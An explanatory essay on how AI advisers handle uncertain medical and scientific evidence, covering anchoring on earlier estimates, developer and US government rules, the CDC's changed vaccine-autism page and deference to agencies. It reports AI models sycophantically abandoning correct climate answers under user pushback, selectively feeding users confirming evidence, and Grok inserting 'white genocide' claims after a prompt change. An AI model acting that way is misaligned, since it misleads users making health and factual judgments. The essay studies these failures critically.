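An adviser in a long conversation also sees its own earlier answers, which can distort its later ones. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied this using records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At intervals over a patient's first day, models estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They saw either the patient's current data alone or that data and their own previous estimate.

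In the main model, Qwen3-8B, the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average errors also grew in the seven other open models. When the researchers kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous estimate from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26.2 percentage points on average.

Letting the earlier estimate influence the answer is a mistake here, even though a Bayesian gives weight to prior beliefs. The current data covered the previous 24 hours and so included nearly everything behind the earlier estimate, which means a model that also gives weight to that estimate counts the same evidence twice. In the controlled test, the researchers had made up the earlier figure, so it was not evidence at all.

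The model also changed its estimate more in response to signs of worsening than to signs of improvement. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. This is partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained after the researchers corrected for this. Missing a deterioration may be worse than raising a false alarm, which would justify acting at a lower probability but not overstating the probability itself.

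These models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the main one was only slightly better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator (AUROC about 0.54). Stronger models may be less easily swayed. Warning Qwen3-8B that its earlier estimate might be wrong made it rely less on that estimate but made its answers slightly less accurate. A more promising approach for an adviser is to answer again from the evidence alone, then compare the new answer with the old one and explain any difference.

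### Pressure from users

Users often object to an answer without giving evidence, and AI systems can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to shift towards what the user seems to believe or want. In November 2026, University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, published a report on how AI models handle climate science. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change.

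Das (2026) reported in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Most correct answers probably survived, but about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This is the most damaging finding, because most of the changes came before anyone had offered a reason. A model that changes its answer when it sees convincing but invented evidence has at least responded to something that looks like a reason.

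In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (July 2026), Cheon found that three small open models did not back away from established science on climate change, vaccines and evolution, or drift into false balance, when users doubted it. As the user's scepticism increased, Meta's Llama used about three times as many phrases asserting the scientific consensus on climate change, Alibaba's Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral hardly changed.

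The two studies differ mainly in when the user objected. Cheon's users expressed doubt in the same message as the question, so the models had no earlier answer to withdraw. In the UNESCO study, the models had already answered, and a user who says "I don't think that's right" is in effect asking for a different answer. Cheon also mostly counted assertive and hedging phrases, whereas the UNESCO researchers checked whether the answers were still correct.

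The results of Cheon's longer conversations are closer to the UNESCO result. As scepticism about climate change grew over five turns, Llama stated facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, and Qwen became less firm overall. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened even in response to single sceptical messages. So a model that holds firm against one sceptical question may still give way when the scepticism persists. Llama's firmer tone in correcting climate myths isn't quite a virtue either, because a user's doubt doesn't make the evidence for climate change stronger.

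#### How much an objection is worth

A user's disagreement is sometimes evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection is then three times as likely if the answer is wrong. An AI system that was 60% sure of its answer should drop to 33%, and may reasonably change it. One that was 99.9% sure should drop only to 99.7%. The system should count the objection only once, even if the same user repeats it five times, because the repetition adds no new evidence about the answer.

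Developers who train models to resist pressure can easily make them resist evidence too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes measuring both resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence. In its tests, a model answers a question and then receives a challenge without evidence ("Are you sure?" or "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer), a reference note with genuine evidence, or the same evidence presented as the user's own claim. A good model keeps its right answers when challenged without evidence and corrects its wrong ones when given evidence, whoever supplies it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that reducing sycophancy makes models generally less responsive to what they read in a conversation. A developer who reports only that a model now gives in less often may therefore have built one that would have ignored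 the results of the RECOVERY trial.

Sycophancy can also mislead users who reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who has a hunch and asks a chatbot for more evidence. The chatbot chooses examples that fit the hunch. The user assumes they are a fair sample, so each one makes the user more confident but no closer to the truth. In April 2020, someone who hoped that hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19 could have collected a dozen encouraging reports this way.

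### Answers with a date and a version

An AI adviser could borrow most of what makes a living guideline trustworthy. When answering an unsettled question, it would say when it last checked the evidence, which may be long before the conversation if it is answering from training. It would name the sources it relied on, with their dates or version numbers, and say how certain the evidence is and what result would change the answer. If the answer had changed, it would give the previous one and the reason for the change.

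On 1 October 2022, such an answer about remdesivir could have read: "WHO suggests remdesivir for severe but not critical COVID-19 (guideline of 16 September 2022). In 2020 it advised against the drug for all hospital patients with COVID-19, but it changed this advice after the final results of a trial of more than 8,000 patients suggested a small reduction in deaths among those not yet on a ventilator. A large new trial in vaccinated people could change the advice again. I last checked today."

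A chatbot should explain why its answer changed, because answers can change for reasons unrelated to the science. The developer may have released a new model, the search may have returned different pages, or the user may have worded the question differently. If the chatbot can't point to a new study or official statement, it should say so. Otherwise, the user may assume that researchers have discovered something.

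Chatbots generally don't go back and correct old conversations, so a revised answer doesn't reach a user who has already left. Someone who asked in late May 2020 whether hydroxychloroquine was dangerous, and was told about a study of 96,032 patients, would normally have learned of its retraction only by asking again or reading the news. A company that stores conversations could search them for answers that relied on a retracted paper or a superseded guideline, and send a short correction to the users who received them.

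Notifying users when the evidence changes would have drawbacks. The company would have to keep and reread people's questions about their health, which many users would not want, so they should be able to choose whether to receive notices. Too many notices would also teach people to ignore them, as doctors ignore most prescription alerts. A sensible rule would be to send one only when the change could affect what the user does. The Surgisphere retraction would have justified a notice to a patient deciding whether to join a hydroxychloroquine trial, but few people would need to hear that a risk ratio had moved from 0.95 to 0.91.

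## Rules set by AI developers and governments

The company that trained an AI adviser largely determines whether it admits doubt or contradicts a health agency. Some developers publish rules about this, and since July 2025 the US government has had a rule for the language models it buys.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The constitution says Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and should avoid "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to placate people or stay out of a controversy.

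This rule is about confidence and doesn't require Claude to distrust agencies. An agency's statement is evidence, and often strong evidence. But Askell and colleagues don't specify how much weight it deserves, so a model could follow the rule while deferring to agencies almost always or hardly ever.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and to give each differing view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence can diverge, as they did when most doctors thought infants should sleep on their stomachs, and the *Model Spec* gives no rule for such cases.

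OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. This is close to Rudner's view that the evidence required depends on the stakes. OpenAI also lists causes of uncertainty, including gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, ambiguous requests and unpredictable events. The list has no entry for questions that researchers have not yet answered. The closest entry covers questions that have no definitive answer because of the nature of the world, such as what would have happened if history had gone differently. One of OpenAI's examples does deal with an open scientific question, whether AI systems are conscious. A model that answers "yes" or "no" breaks the rule, and a good answer reports that the question is under debate.

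OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. If the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points, a model does best by abstaining when its confidence is below 56%, hedging between 56% and 91%, and answering plainly above 91%. If they score 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, the order is the same but hedging is never the best choice, and the model does best by abstaining below 50% confidence and answering plainly above it.

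Unless someone asks for numbers, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and to avoid percentages, though they may give ranges for quantities. There is a case for this because models' percentages are often badly calibrated, but different readers interpret phrases like "it might be" very differently.

OpenAI also makes its rule on uncertainty easier to override than its rules on truthfulness and objectivity. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override the rules on truthfulness and objectivity. The rule on uncertainty is a "guideline", which a model may set aside if the context suggests that the user would prefer something else.

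OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update in August 2026, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". But the notes also show that in March 2026, after users complained, OpenAI changed one of ChatGPT's models to give fewer unnecessary caveats. The benefit to users depends on which caveats the model still gives.

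In its published guidelines for the Gemini app, Google tells the app to avoid inaccurate answers that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, such as medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus. The guideline refers to consensus rather than any agency's position, so Gemini has to work out what the consensus is. In May 2025, xAI began publishing the system prompts for its model Grok, which are the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. In one of the first, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". xAI has changed the prompts often since then.

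### The American rule for federal purchases

On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order is mainly about diversity policy, but it also says federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful, prioritise scientific inquiry and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

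The order applies to agencies' purchases, so it doesn't regulate the chatbots that the public uses. Each agency head must put the requirement into new contracts. If a model doesn't comply, the vendor gets a reasonable time to fix it. If it still doesn't comply, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

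The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the rule. Agencies may ask for more, such as test results. The guidance sets no common test or pass mark, in line with the order's instruction to avoid being too prescriptive. Each agency therefore judges for itself whether a model admits enough uncertainty.

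The order's definitions and procedures do not settle which information counts as "reliable". Four months after the order, a change to a federal health website showed how much the meaning of that word matters.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC told parents on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 the agency replaced this with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

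The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top of the page with an asterisk. A footnote said that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

The evidence against a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism is extensive. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The vaccine did not raise the risk among children with autistic siblings either. Cochrane's reviewers combined this study with an earlier Danish one, for a total of about 1.2 million children, and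 rated the evidence of no association as moderate certainty.

Another Danish study, published in 2025, examined the aluminium salts in several infant vaccines. Among 1.2 million children, each additional milligram of aluminium was associated with a 7% lower rate of neurodevelopmental disorders (confidence interval 3% to 10%). Aluminium is very unlikely to protect children from these disorders, so the result probably reflects a small bias. For example, parents who notice early signs of a disorder may delay vaccinations. A bias of that size could hide a very small harm but not a large one.

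The CDC's new text is fair in one respect, because "Vaccines do not cause autism" covers every vaccine and researchers have studied some much more than others. In 2012 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between MMR and autism. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link. The committee did consider the one available study of that vaccine, but set it aside because it relied on voluntary reports of side effects and had no unvaccinated children for comparison.

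#### Ruling out a possibility

The CDC's text treats a claim that something is harmless as evidence-based only if studies have ruled out any harm. No study can do this, because every estimate has a margin of error. The upper end of Hviid's interval is a 2% increase in risk. About 1% of the children had autism, so that increase would mean one additional case in roughly 5,000 children. A study ten times as large would reduce the margin, but someone could still propose an effect too small for it to rule out.

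Large studies can provide stronger evidence against large harms than against small ones. Assuming Hviid's estimate follows a bell curve around the true value, the result was about a million times more likely if MMR has no effect than if it raises the risk of autism by 20%. For a 5% increase the factor is about nine, and for a 1% increase it is only about 1.4. These figures ignore bias, so a million is too high to take literally. Still, the study is strong evidence against any effect large enough to explain much of the rise in autism diagnoses, but weak evidence against a tiny one.

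If health agencies applied the CDC's standard consistently, they could not reassure the public about any risk, because nobody has ruled out even that car seats cause autism. People normally call a claim evidence-based when the best available studies support it and the degree of certainty can be stated. In its March 2020 post, WHO treated a lack of proof of airborne spread as disproof. The CDC made the opposite mistake when it withdrew a well-supported claim because the alternative had not been absolutely disproved.

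An accurate answer would be that large studies have found no increase in autism after the MMR vaccine or with greater exposure to aluminium from vaccines, and that researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less closely. It could add that the CDC changed its page because the health secretary ordered it to, not because of a new study.

#### What AI systems do with the page

The small open models that Cheon tested kept to the established science on vaccines, but they answered from their training data, most of which probably predates the CDC's change. A chatbot that searches the web is more exposed to that change. Schuster and colleagues found that models give more weight to government sources than to newspapers, which usually makes sense but would favour the CDC's new text here. The page's heading also contradicts its first paragraph, so a system's answer will depend on which of the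 two it retrieves.

The executive order doesn't settle whether the CDC's page counts as reliable information. If it does, then reliable information about vaccines and autism is contradictory, and a model sold to a federal agency must acknowledge uncertainty. If it doesn't, the model may treat the question as largely settled, but the vendor has to defend that choice to the government that published the page. The Department of Health and Human Services, which gave its staff access to ChatGPT in September 2025, would be judging answers about a text that its own secretary ordered.

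### Whether an AI adviser should defer to official bodies

Supporters of deference to official bodies can argue that these bodies are much more accountable than the people who decide how to train a chatbot. Legislators can question the head of an agency, courts can overturn its decisions, and an inquiry such as Hallett's can read its minutes. Official bodies also see unpublished data, and advice based on several randomised trials usually lasts, as it did in the American heart guidelines.

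A model's own judgment, by contrast, has a mixed record. Even the best model in the MedEvidence test often disagreed with Cochrane's reviewers, though newer models may do better. Independent judgment can also make a model easier to manipulate, as Collins and colleagues did with their fringe physics papers.

Opponents reply that official bodies can be slow, as WHO was over airborne spread, or can follow political orders, as the CDC did over autism. They can also disagree with each other. On 11 December 2025 WHO's committee on vaccine safety reviewed 31 studies and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. An adviser told to follow official bodies would then have needed its own judgment to choose between WHO and the CDC.

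A model should usually defer to an agency that is more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and a model about 80%, and their errors are independent. The agency will be right and the model wrong on 19% of questions (0.95 × 0.2), and the reverse will be true on 4% (0.05 × 0.8). When the two disagree, the agency will therefore be right about 83% of the time (19/23).

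The 95% comes from questions that the agency's scientists answered in the usual way, so it no longer applies if a minister dictates the answer. If the dictated answer is no better than a coin toss, the model will be right in 80% of its disagreements with the agency. An adviser should therefore consider how an agency reached its position as well as which agency it was.

There are often visible signs that an official position does not reflect the evidence. An agency that has changed its mind for scientific reasons can normally point to a new study or review, name the panel that assessed it, and explain what was wrong with the old view. The CDC's new text cited mostly old reports, and former CDC officials said that the agency's scientists had not been consulted. Nobody had ordered WHO's mistake over airborne spread, so the signs were different. WHO's wording was much firmer than the evidence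 justified, and other official bodies were already taking airborne precautions.

The strongest objection to this approach is that someone has to decide when an agency has stopped working properly. A developer that dislikes a government could train its model to discount every agency that the government runs, and describe this as following the evidence. A developer that wants federal contracts could train its model to trust all of them. Users can't easily detect either bias from a single answer.

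An adviser can reduce this risk by always reporting the official position, even when it gives reasons to doubt that position. Users often need to know the official position even if it is wrong, because it can determine what an insurer covers or a school requires. Knowing it also lets them check the adviser's reasons against the agency's.

### One system and a billion users

When many people use the same chatbot, a single error can affect all of them. Suppose that 1,000 doctors each have a 5% chance of being wrong about a treatment, independently of each other, and that each advises one patient. About 50 patients will get bad advice, and almost never more than 80. If all 1,000 patients instead ask one AI system that also has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all of them get bad advice and a 95% chance that none do.

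An error shared by every copy of an AI system is harder to notice than one doctor's error. A patient who sees a second doctor will probably hear a different opinion, while a patient who asks the same system again may get the same mistake. Another company's system may repeat it too if it was trained on much the same text. But a company can correct its model for everyone in a day, much faster than anyone could retrain every doctor.

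One change to a chatbot's system prompt can quickly affect its answers on many subjects. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing its prompts in response.

Both sides of the dispute over deference can cite the scale at which chatbots are used. Opponents of deference can point out that if every chatbot had deferred to WHO in April 2020, all of them would have denied airborne spread, and aerosol scientists would have had a harder time getting a hearing. Supporters can respond that if every chatbot used its own judgment, a handful of companies could shift public opinion on a medical question without anyone voting for them or being able to question them.

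Askell and colleagues accept that Claude could have an outsized influence on society. They want it to prefer approaches that help people weigh evidence themselves, and to avoid making everyone's views the same. They also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. This is good advice for an open question, where describing the evidence and the main positions lets people reach different conclusions. It helps less when a parent asks whether to vaccinate a baby next week. Most parents who ask that want a recommendation, and withholding one could also do harm on a large scale.

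### Which rules anyone can test

Developers mostly judge their own compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its models follow its *Model Spec*. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 specific points in the document. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

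These figures probably show real progress since GPT-4o, but they are less informative about any particular rule. There are fewer than three conversations for each point, so a model could handle uncertainty badly with almost no effect on its overall score. The model that did the grading got the top score, leading GPT-5.4 Thinking by about 12 conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and note that the test uses simple everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model.

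Outside groups are beginning to check chatbots' answers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a 2026 benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. For the first report, they marked by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

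Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, several presented a rule from one part of the UK as applying to the whole country, and in a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. Asking every day is a strength of the method, because a tester who asked only on Monday would have missed the mistake made on Sunday.

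Full Fact's benchmark is less useful for the dispute over whether AI systems should defer to official sources. The government's rules determine who can claim asylum support, so a chatbot does well by following them, but a government page about vaccines and autism can be wrong. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. Its method of asking questions repeatedly would work equally well on unsettled science if its staff could agree on model answers.

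Some of the developers' rules are easy to test without knowing the right answer. OpenAI tells its models not to change the facts in an answer to suit a user's phrasing, and a tester can check this by asking the same question in a hopeful tone and then a sceptical one, and comparing the facts in the answers.

Testing whether a model follows the American rule on acknowledging uncertainty requires a reference for how certain each answer is. A tester could use published GRADE ratings, which grade the certainty of evidence, and expect the model to express clear doubt about outcomes with low or very low certainty and to answer plainly about those with high certainty. The test needs both groups because a model that hedged everything would pass a test made up only of uncertain outcomes.

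Anthropic's rule about official bodies is much harder to test. A tester would need cases in which an agency later turned out to be wrong, but current models' training data already includes the outcomes of the famous ones. The tester could instead record a model's answers to today's disputes and wait, perhaps for years, for the disputes to be settled. The tester would also have to record how confident the model was when it agreed with an agency that proved right. Otherwise, a model that contradicted every agency would look perceptive whenever one of them made a mistake.

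The ban on epistemic cowardice depends on motive, which nobody can determine from a single answer, since a vague reply may come from timidity or from ignorance. A tester could get some evidence by comparing topics. If a model is much vaguer about vaccines than about an uncontroversial drug with equally good evidence, it is probably avoiding the controversy. Askell and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that relying mainly on judgment makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate, but they chose this approach because rigid rules fail in unforeseen cases.
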